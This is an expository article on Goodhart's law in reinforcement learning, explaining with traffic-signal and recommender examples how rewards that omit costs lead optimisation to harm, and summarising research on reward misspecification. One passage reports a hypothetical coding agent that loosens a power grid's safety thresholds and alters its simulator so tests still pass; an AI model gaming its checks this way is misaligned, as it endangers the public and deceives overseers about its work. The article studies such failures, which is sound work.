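# Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning: what happens when a reward leaves out other people's costs

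## What does it mean for a reward to leave out someone's costs?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. People write the rule that sets the score, called the reward function, and it usually leaves out some of what they care about. If it leaves out a cost to someone, such as the time pedestrians lose at a crossing, the program can earn an excellent score while increasing that cost. A related problem, known to economists since the 1970s as Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it.

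### States, actions, policies and returns

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it by six components: states, actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. The problem of controlling a set of traffic lights can be described with these six components.

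The state describes the situation at one moment, which here means how many cars are waiting on each road, which light is green, and how many people are standing at the kerb. An action is a choice available to the controller at that moment, either holding the green light or switching it. Cars arrive partly at random, so the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the controller acts. The reward function assigns a number to every pair of state and action, for instance minus one for each waiting car.

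A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in every state. It can be simple and doesn't have to be learned. For example, "switch whenever five cars are waiting on the side road" is a policy.

Each run of the lights produces a history of states and actions, and the rewards along that history add up to a total:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

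Here $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that, and a reward of 10 at every step forever adds up to 100. Costs are discounted in the same way, so a harm that arrives 20 steps from now counts for about 12 per cent of its size. A designer who includes a slow-building harm in the reward can therefore still come close to leaving it out.

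Because arrivals are random, one policy can produce many histories. The policy's expected return, or return for short, is the average of $G$ over all of them, weighted by probability. An optimal policy is one with the highest return.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) explains in its summary of the field that a learning program has to explore because it starts without full knowledge of how the environment works or where the rewards lie. The program tries actions, records the rewards that follow and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. It ranks two policies with the same return as equal, even if one holds a crowd at the kerb for five minutes. Even though a camera counts the crowd and the state includes that count, the count can only help the controller move cars unless the reward also depends on it.

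### Proxy reward and true reward

Karwowski and colleagues argue that in practice it is often better to think of the reward function as a proxy for an objective that nobody has managed to write down, although textbooks treat it as the definition of the task. The true reward would count everything the evaluator cares about, with the right weights, while the proxy reward is the measurable one the system trains on.

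Designers use proxies when their real goal is hard to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the example of a recommender system whose engineers would like to optimise for users' well-being but use clicks or watch time instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists older examples: test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Neth also grants that when the real value is too complicated to measure, a simple proxy lets people reach a decision at all.

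In the simplest case the two rewards differ by a single term:

$$R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{proxy}} - w\,C$$

$C$ is the cost that the true reward includes and the proxy leaves out. The weight $w$ converts a unit of that cost into units of reward. If $C$ is pedestrians' lost time in minutes and $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the benefit to drivers, then $w$ is the driver benefit needed to offset one minute of a pedestrian's lost time.

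That conversion is a large assumption. Neth points out that using a utility function that includes several people's well-being means assuming that the problem of comparing gains and losses between them is already solved. Readers can accept the model without believing that anyone has solved it, because the model is meant to show that the proxy can fail badly even when a correct trade-off exists.

### Goodhart's law

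In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly used monetary targets to control inflation. Each country targeted the measure of the money supply that had kept the most stable relationship with nominal income, meaning national income in current prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls the episode in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets.

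At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated his law that any "observed statistical regularity" "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway joke and based it on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still quoted it almost fifty years later in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, gives page 308 for the quotation. Hoskin had made the same point a year earlier in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996),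 a chapter on accountability, writing that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

The popular form of Goodhart's law is neater than the original but leaves out two things. Goodhart hedged his claim with "tend to", and he was describing a relationship between a measure and something else. A central bank watches the money supply because it has moved together with something else, and that link is what collapses under pressure. The measure itself can stay accurate. For example, a count of cars passing through a junction remains correct however badly everyone else fares there.

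Goodhart explained the collapse by how people react. Once the authorities steer by a number, the people they control have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities have a reason to look away so that they can claim success. In reinforcement learning, a proxy can fail without either reaction, as it does at a crossing where the pedestrians aren't trying to game the signal. The proxy tracks the true reward across some range of policies, perhaps the signal timings that engineers have tried before, but the training process searches outside that range. So Karwowski and colleagues restate the law for reinforcement learning as a curve in which the true reward rises at first as optimisation of the proxy increases, then falls once the correlation between them breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a wider usage, in which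 the name covers several distinct ways of pushing a metric until more optimisation is useless or harmful.

### Two ways for a cost to go missing

Suppose a city's traffic department installs a learning controller at a junction. The department is responsible for everyone who uses the junction, including pedestrians, but the engineers write a reward that counts only vehicles. They may have done so because the road sensors detect only vehicles, or they may have had a camera and not thought of the crossing. Either way, the reward misstates the department's own aim, and the engineers would call it a mistake if they saw how long pedestrians now wait. The same kind of omission occurs in a stock example from the safety literature, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues repeat, where a robot breaks a vase because it stood on the shortest path between two points. The person who sent the robot would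 normally want the vase intact, but the instruction did not mention it.

Now suppose a private company runs the lights under a contract that pays it per vehicle. It writes the same reward, and pedestrians lose the same amount of time. But this time the reward matches the company's aim, because the company has no stake in the pedestrians and does not answer to them. The pedestrians' lost time is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who chooses the action. Exhaust fumes are the usual example, since drivers do not pay for the damage their fumes do to other people's lungs.

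Whether a proxy is in error therefore depends on whose true reward we compare it with. Judged by the designer's true reward, only the city has made a proxy error. The company's proxy matches its true reward, so Goodhart's law never applies by that standard, however hard the company optimises. Society counts the pedestrians in both cases, so by its standard both rewards are wrong by the same amount.

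Hennessy and Goodhart give a case in which one of the two problems occurs without the other. Their case concerns statistical prediction, but the same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. A statistician fits a model on honest data and publishes it, as a lender might with a credit score. People who know the model can then alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a better score. If the statistician doesn't anticipate this, her predictions will be too high, by an amount Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias. If she does, she can work out in advance how much people will alter their data and adjust the model to cancel the effect. In the paper's equilibrium, her predictions are as good as if she had seen the unaltered data, so she no longer has a measurement problem.

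Even after the statistician adjusts her model to correct every error that matters to her, people still bear the cost of altering their data, because anyone who stopped would score worse. The manipulation achieves nothing, and her objective, which is to predict accurately, leaves out its cost. Hennessy and Goodhart show, for one common type of regression, that a planner who counted this cost would penalise large coefficients more heavily than the statistician does, which would weaken the incentive to manipulate. They call the difference an externality.

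Writers on AI safety do not always distinguish costs a designer leaves out by mistake from costs the designer does not mind imposing on others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on "side effects", the unintended changes a system makes to its surroundings. Amodei and his co-authors regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." This usefully makes the test whether somebody ends up worse off, but it leaves open whether the designer minds. The remedy depends heavily on the answer, because a city that left out a cost by mistake needs information, whereas a company that does not mind the cost needs a reason to change, such as a rule, a different contract or a tax on the externality. Many real designers fall between these cases. A traffic department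 may owe something to pedestrians in principle but hear mostly from drivers.

### Three kinds of faulty reward

Pan and colleagues approach the matter from the side of form. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulated tasks and sorted them into three kinds, which they explain with traffic:

- Misweighting, or wrong weights: the designer cares about commute time and about acceleration, which drives carbon emissions, and gives acceleration too little weight.
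- Ontological misspecification, or the wrong concept: the designer wants less congestion and measures it by average speed when average commute time is what counts.
- Scope misspecification, or too narrow a scope: a city monitors speed only on the highways, and congestion moves to the local streets.

Swapping commute time for speed sounds harmless, but in the authors' simulated highway merge it ended with cars stuck on the ramp.

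An omitted cost does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. Mathematically, it has a weight of zero, which makes it look like an extreme case of misweighting. But Pan and colleagues reserve that label for rewards that count the same things in different proportions. They classify their clearest example of an omission as a "wrong concept". In this example, a simulated pandemic response, the true reward balances health, the economy and political cost, while the proxy ignores political cost. They give the same label to an insulin controller whose reward tracks the patient's health risk but not the economic cost of the treatment. The label is a little awkward, because they define it as using different quantities to capture the same idea, and leaving out political cost is hardly another way of capturing it. Where the cost falls outside the monitored area, as on the local streets, the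 omission is plainly one of scope.

Neth uses a clearer term, "subset proxy", for a proxy that depends on only some of the $n$ features of the world that determine the true utility. Neth distinguishes this from a proxy that has all the features but the wrong weights, and from one that tracks a different feature that happens to correlate with the goal. A reward that omits a cost is a subset proxy, whichever of Pan's categories it falls under.

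A reward alone doesn't show whether its designer left out someone's costs by mistake. If a city is responsible to the residents of its side streets but its reward measures only highway traffic, the city has misstated its own aim. A highway agency with no duty to those residents could write the same reward and be satisfied with it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a signal controller at a junction can adopt one of four timings. One, called Present, is already in use. The other three give vehicles progressively more green time and pedestrians progressively less. Pedestrian cost is the burden on pedestrians beyond what Present imposes. It has a weight of one, so one unit of pedestrian cost cancels one unit of vehicle gain. The numbers are also invented and are in arbitrary units.

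| Timing | Vehicle gain | Pedestrian cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mild | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Strong | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Extreme | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The proxy reward is the vehicle gain and the true reward is the net value. A controller that maximises vehicle gain adopts Extreme, which has the largest vehicle gain (13) but the lowest net value. Installing the controller therefore makes the junction worse, lowering its net value from 4 under Present to 1 under Extreme.

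If each timing earns the same reward at every step, discounting does not change how the timings rank. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each return is ten times the per-step reward. The vehicle-only return is then 130 for Extreme and 40 for Present, so an engineer who looks only at that return will see a threefold improvement, even though the true return falls from 40 to 10.

The private company, which is paid per vehicle, would find nothing wrong with this table, but the city would want Mild. Moving from Present to Mild increases both the faulty vehicle-only reward, from 4 to 10, and the correct reward, net value, from 4 to 9. Beyond Mild, the two rewards favour different timings. The final step, from Strong to Extreme, adds one unit of vehicle gain and eight units of pedestrian cost.

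## Why does optimisation push an omitted cost up?

In the junction table, pedestrians lose something each time vehicles gain only because the numbers were invented that way. A reward that ignores pedestrians gives a controller no reason to harm them unless they compete with vehicles for something scarce. At a junction, both share the same seconds of a signal cycle, so a controller can give cars more green time by taking it from people on foot. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this situation mathematically and worked out when an incomplete objective becomes harmful.

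### A model of scarcity

In the model, a human designer can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute the human values. The human's utility $U(s)$, which serves as the true reward, is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. An omitted cost therefore has to enter with its sign reversed. For instance, pedestrians' waiting time becomes pedestrians' time saved, and the cost goes up when that attribute goes down.

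A feasibility limit stops the robot from raising every attribute at once. It has the form $F(s) \le 0$, where $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value, $b_i$.

The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the rest "unmentioned". The robot then changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value, or grows without bound if there is none. The designer knows nothing else about how the robot behaves, so the theorems below hold for any optimisation method that meets these conditions.

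### Where the unmentioned attributes end up

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that strictly increases in each of its $J$ attributes. If the state converges to some point $s^*$, every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound, $s^*_k = b_k$.

Suppose the robot has settled on a state where pedestrians' time saved is still above its floor. Because $F$ rises strictly with every attribute, lowering the time saved slightly frees part of the allowance, which the robot can use to increase something the proxy counts, such as vehicle flow. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, since the proxy depends on vehicle flow and not on pedestrians, so the robot had not finished optimising. The same argument applies to a robot that has no information about pedestrians.

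Theorem 1 alone does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal". As an invented example, suppose two attributes, $x$ and $y$, share ten units of a resource, and neither can fall below zero. Each unit of $x$ adds 10 to the human's utility, and each unit of $y$ adds 1. Optimising a proxy that counts only $x$ drives $y$ to zero, as in the theorem, and gives a utility of 100, which is also the most the human could have got with a complete objective.

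### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four squares at 100.

The best feasible state is $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, whose squares add up to 100 and whose utility is 20. The designer gives the robot a proxy made only of revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the robot ends with diversity and well-being at 0 and revenue and engagement at $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07 each, for a utility of about 14.1.

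The example starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed does. The table shows one possible path from there, using invented starting values.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

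Raising the proxy also raises utility at first, because revenue and engagement start out scarce and the human gains from having more of them. Past the balanced point, each further increase in the proxy lowers utility, and the last step adds about 0.14 to the proxy while reducing utility by almost 1.9. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises early, levels off and then falls quickly. They found this pattern for every pair of attributes they could put in the proxy.

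Whether the users end up worse off than before depends on where the system started. From $(2, 2, 6, 6)$, utility falls overall from 16 to 14.1. From $(1, 1, 6, 6)$, it starts at 14 and ends slightly higher, at 14.1, but well short of 20.

The loss is also limited in a way that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not point out. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is non-negative. A diversity score of −1 uses as much of the allowance as a score of +1, so the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and utility stays at 14.1 however low the floor is. They present the example as meeting the conditions of their second theorem, but strictly it satisfies the model's assumption about $F$ only where no attribute is negative.

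### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It relies on a definition. A problem is *$u$-costly*, for some utility level $u$, if every path that brings the proxy score to its highest possible value also brings utility down to $u$ or lower. More exactly, writing $\tilde U$ for the proxy:

- if $\limsup \tilde U = \sup \tilde U$ along the path, then $\liminf U \le u$;
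- if $\lim \tilde U = \sup \tilde U$, then $\lim U \le u$.

The theorem then states that the set

$$\{\, s \in \mathbb{R}^L : F(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact for every real $u$ if and only if the following holds: for every real $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on $J < L$ attributes, and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$.

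The set contains the feasible states that are good enough, with $u$ as the threshold. Compact means closed and bounded, and continuity already makes the set closed, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or bad. The case of $x$ and $y$ fails this condition because, if the floor allows it, the robot can lower $y$ by one and raise $x$ by one forever, and the human gains 9 each time.

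The requirement $b_k < B$ means that the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the theorem, we first choose how bad an outcome to consider, then choose a floor for the attribute low enough to guarantee that outcome. For a real system with a fixed floor, the theorem guarantees only losses that the floor allows.

The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that one of the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor is low enough, an unmentioned attribute can be lowered from that state and the freed allowance used to raise a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least $u$. A robot that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum must therefore end up in a state with utility below $u$.

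A change to the recommender's constraint makes the loss unlimited. Suppose each extra unit of an attribute doubles the allowance that attribute uses, so that the limit is $2^{s_1} + 2^{s_2} + 2^{s_3} + 2^{s_4} \le 64$. The balanced state is $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, with a utility of 16. If the proxy counts two attributes and the floor is 0, utility ends at about 9.9. With a floor of −10, it ends at about −10, and with a floor of −100, at about −190. Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 raises the best proxy score by less than 0.1, but the robot still gives up a hundred units each of diversity and well-being to get it, because the proxy doesn't count them.

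Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe which problems tend to meet the compactness condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial F / \partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of allowance spent on it. The condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that $U$ and $F$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that no attribute ever becomes almost free to increase. This covers the familiar case of diminishing returns, where the first minutes of green time are worth more to drivers than the last.

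Many harms have a natural limit. A pedestrian who crosses at the next green light can't wait longer than one signal cycle. If diversity and well-being in the original recommender could not fall below 4, utility would end at 19.7, only slightly below the best possible. But the harm at the limit can be terrible, as it is when a controller trades away a patient's health, so a designer needs to know where the limit is.

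### When the omitted cost does not compete

The argument depends on $F$ rising with the omitted attribute. If pedestrians cross by a footbridge, taking time from them frees none for vehicles, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails. The optimiser then has no incentive to hurt or protect them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case, a robot can destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy. To exclude such waste, they also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy gain requires.

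Economists had studied competition between tasks thirty years earlier, in the theory of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

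In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides her attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and her personal cost depends only on the total attention she gives. She will do some of both only if the last hour spent on each brings her the same return. The unmeasured task brings no extra pay, so if the measured task carries any bonus, she gives it all her attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Among contracts whose pay is linear in measured performance, the best then has a fixed wage and no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

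When the tasks are not perfect substitutes, the best bonus depends on how far they compete. For a worker who is indifferent to risk and does some of both tasks, it is

$$a = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $c_{12}$ measures how much the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and $c_{22}$, which is positive, measures how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks are independent, $c_{12}$ is zero and the employer should pay the full value $B_1$. If they compete, $c_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should be lower, sometimes even negative. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order ones, $c_{12}$ is negative, and the employer should pay more than $B_1$ because effort on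 the measured task also leads the worker to do more of the unmeasured one.

Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms, which found that difficulty measuring individual sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. This supports the claim that measurement shapes contracts, but it doesn't directly show how much unmeasured work a bonus displaces.

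*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), the Nobel Prize's official summary of the award Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, describes the practical lesson as keeping overall incentives weak when some tasks are hard to measure. This lesson applies only partly to reinforcement learning. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a builder on a fixed wage still builds the house. A learning program has no such willingness to work, so it learns nothing useful from a reward that stays the same whatever it does. Weak incentives can help it only if it starts from a policy that already handles the unmeasured task acceptably.

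### Neglect under a fixed budget

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI systems. An AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The system acts on a mixture of the evaluation's weights and the designer's true weights. A parameter $\lambda$, strictly between 0 and 1, sets how much the evaluation counts. A dimension with true weight $w_i$ and evaluation weight $r_i$ gets an effective weight of $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$ if the evaluation covers it, and only $(1-\lambda) w_i$ if it doesn't.

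They prove that the system never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the ideal allocation would, and puts in strictly less if both allocations give every dimension some effort. Total value is then lower than the best achievable. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the effort budget is 100. The ideal split is 50 and 50, for a total value of 14.1. If the evaluation covers one dimension at its correct weight and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The system then puts 80 into the covered dimension and 20 into the other, for a total value of 13.4.

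This loss is relative to the best achievable result. An earlier system that split 30 units evenly would have produced a total of 7.7, so the newer one is better overall and even on the neglected dimension, where quality rises from 3.9 to 4.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is stronger, because under it optimisation can leave the world worse than it was at the start. The results differ because quality in Wang and Huang's model starts at zero, so a system can neglect it but not push it below its starting level, whereas a traffic controller can take away time that pedestrians already had.

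Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" and say that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable. Most of the axioms are mild, but the proof also assumes that effort on one dimension contributes nothing to another. They acknowledge that when dimensions are correlated, work on a measured one can benefit an unmeasured one. They argue that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of complementary tasks suggests that the size of the distortion could vary greatly between tasks. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

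They also prove that if the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools a system can use, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. They conclude that the distortion grows too, but this needs a further argument, because their main proposition shows only that some distortion exists at any given level of coverage.

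### Strong and weak optimisers

A robot that stops early may never reach the part of its path where utility falls. In the recommender table, a robot that stops at a proxy score of 10 achieves the highest possible utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result for efficient robots, assuming diminishing returns and smooth functions. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and assigns them the same value as the human does, then any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises utility. At $(2, 2, 6, 6)$ those attributes are revenue and engagement, which return three times as much utility per unit of allowance as the other two.

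The choice of attributes in the proxy matters even for a weak optimiser. If the recommender starts at $(3.74, 3.74, 6, 6)$, where the allowance is fully used, and the proxy counts only diversity and well-being, utility falls from the first step. A designer could instead revise the proxy as the sensitivities change, which is one remedy for unknown costs.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the opposite extreme, a system capable enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it has. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which are rewards that depend on outcomes but not on the actions that led to them. In one hypothetical case, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward is based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens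 the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reward omits the risk of a catastrophic blackout, and that risk grows as the score improves.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that acts without any information will probably fall over and do little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward $r^*$ that a proxy $\hat r$ must contain to stay above the threshold:

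$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number $v$ is the average result of maximising a random reward plus half its standard deviation. The last factor is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows as $v$ approaches zero. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or only 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for the coding agent by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

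The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes within a known group share the same reward, but the groups are still independent. Neither version fits a reward that is correct except for one missing term, which a designer who discovers the omission may be able to add with one line of code. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, and that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They are concerned about systems capable enough to find failures faster than anyone can list them.

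The same paper has a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law", for a system that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than acting without information. The theorem does not give the right level of pressure for a designer who already has a faulty reward. Karwowski and colleagues address when to stop optimising in Markov decision processes.

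## When does more optimisation turn from help into harm?

In the recommender example, utility rose until the proxy score reached 10, then fell. Karwowski and colleagues explain how the same rise and fall happens in a Markov decision process, where a system must choose a policy instead of setting attributes directly. They represent each policy as a point and each reward as a direction. The true return can start to fall when training reaches the edge of the region that policies can occupy.

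### Policies as points

A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Suppose, for example, that the junction is always in the same state and the controller picks one of the four timings in every signal cycle. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the entries add up to 10. A controller that always picks Present has the occupancy measure $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, and one that tosses a coin to choose between Present and Mild has $(5, 5, 0, 0)$.

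The return is the dot product of the occupancy measure and the reward. To calculate it, we multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action and add up the results:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a) = \eta^{\pi}\cdot R.$$

For the coin-tossing controller, the vehicle-only return is 5 × 4 + 5 × 10 = 70, and the true return is 5 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 65. Changing the reward changes the policy's score but not its occupancy measure, which is the same in both sums.

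A list of numbers matches a policy only if no entry is negative and the visits balance, meaning that the discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These conditions are linear, so the lists that satisfy them form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners like a cube, but usually in many more dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. At the one-state junction, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one timing at each corner.

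Because the return is linear, it changes at a constant rate along any straight line, and at least one corner always has the highest return. Training on a proxy therefore moves the policy towards the corner with the highest proxy return, and an omitted cost does not affect which corner that is.

### Where the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by the angle between them, after discarding any part of a reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically. The researchers then consider a system that starts inside the polytope and follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

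While the system is inside the polytope, it moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, this also raises the true return. When the system reaches a face of the polytope, it cannot pass through, so it turns and moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising. A path can meet many faces before it ends at a corner. The true return may start to fall at any of them, or it may keep rising to the end.

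Karwowski and colleagues prove that, along the path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Late in training, the system may be moving almost at right angles to the proxy's direction, so its behaviour changes a great deal for very little extra proxy reward. They use this to explain why harm becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases. They expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent because it resembles gradient-based methods, but they do not prove this.

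We can see the turn by plotting the four timings with vehicle gain on the horizontal axis and pedestrian cost on the vertical axis. Present is at (4, 0), Mild at (10, 1), Strong at (12, 4) and Extreme at (13, 12), and mixtures of the timings fill the four-sided shape between them. The proxy increases fastest straight to the right. The true reward increases fastest to the right and downwards at 45 degrees, because it subtracts one unit for each unit of pedestrian cost. From Present, the controller cannot move straight to the right, because no mixture increases vehicle gain without some pedestrian cost. It takes the closest available direction, along the edge to Mild, and then follows the edges to Strong and Extreme.

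| Edge | Change in vehicle gain | Change in pedestrian cost | Cost per unit of gain | Change in net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to Mild | +6 | +1 | 0.17 | +5 |
| Mild to Strong | +2 | +3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Strong to Extreme | +1 | +8 | 8 | −7 |

Along this path the proxy rises from 4 to 10, 12 and 13, while net value goes from 4 to 9, 8 and 1. Net value rises when pedestrians lose less than one unit for each unit that vehicles gain, which happens only on the edge to Mild.

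The turning point depends on the weight given to pedestrian costs. If a unit of pedestrian cost cancelled only a tenth of a unit of vehicle gain, Extreme would have the highest net value of the four timings, at 11.8, and a controller that ignored pedestrians would still make the right choice. Extreme remains the best timing at any weight below one eighth. At a weight above 6, every step away from Present lowers the true return.

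The benefit of stopping early also depends on the route the controller takes. The plot flattens the tetrahedron, and steepest ascent in the tetrahedron does not follow these edges. Starting from Present, the controller mixes in all three other timings at once, Extreme most of all, until it no longer uses Present. By then its average vehicle gain is 12.5, but its net value has risen only from 4 to 4.09, and it then falls to 3.8 and later to 1. The controller never comes near Mild's net value of 9 on this route, so even stopping at the best point would gain it almost nothing.

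### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the rise and fall is in several kinds of artificial environment. Gridworld is a square grid, at most 14 cells wide, where the system moves one cell at a time or waits. Cliff is a smaller grid with a row of penalty cells that the system may slip into when moving beside them. RandomMDP has up to 512 states and random transition probabilities, and TreeMDP is a branching tree up to nine levels deep.

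For each environment they drew two reward functions at random and set between 10 and 90 per cent of the values to zero. One of the two served as the true reward $R_0$. They blended it with the other, $R_1$, to make ten proxies of the form

$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1,$$

which move away from the true reward as $t$ grows from 0 to 1. They then computed a policy for each proxy at a range of optimisation pressures. Under low pressure the policy acts almost at random, and under full pressure it is optimal for the proxy.

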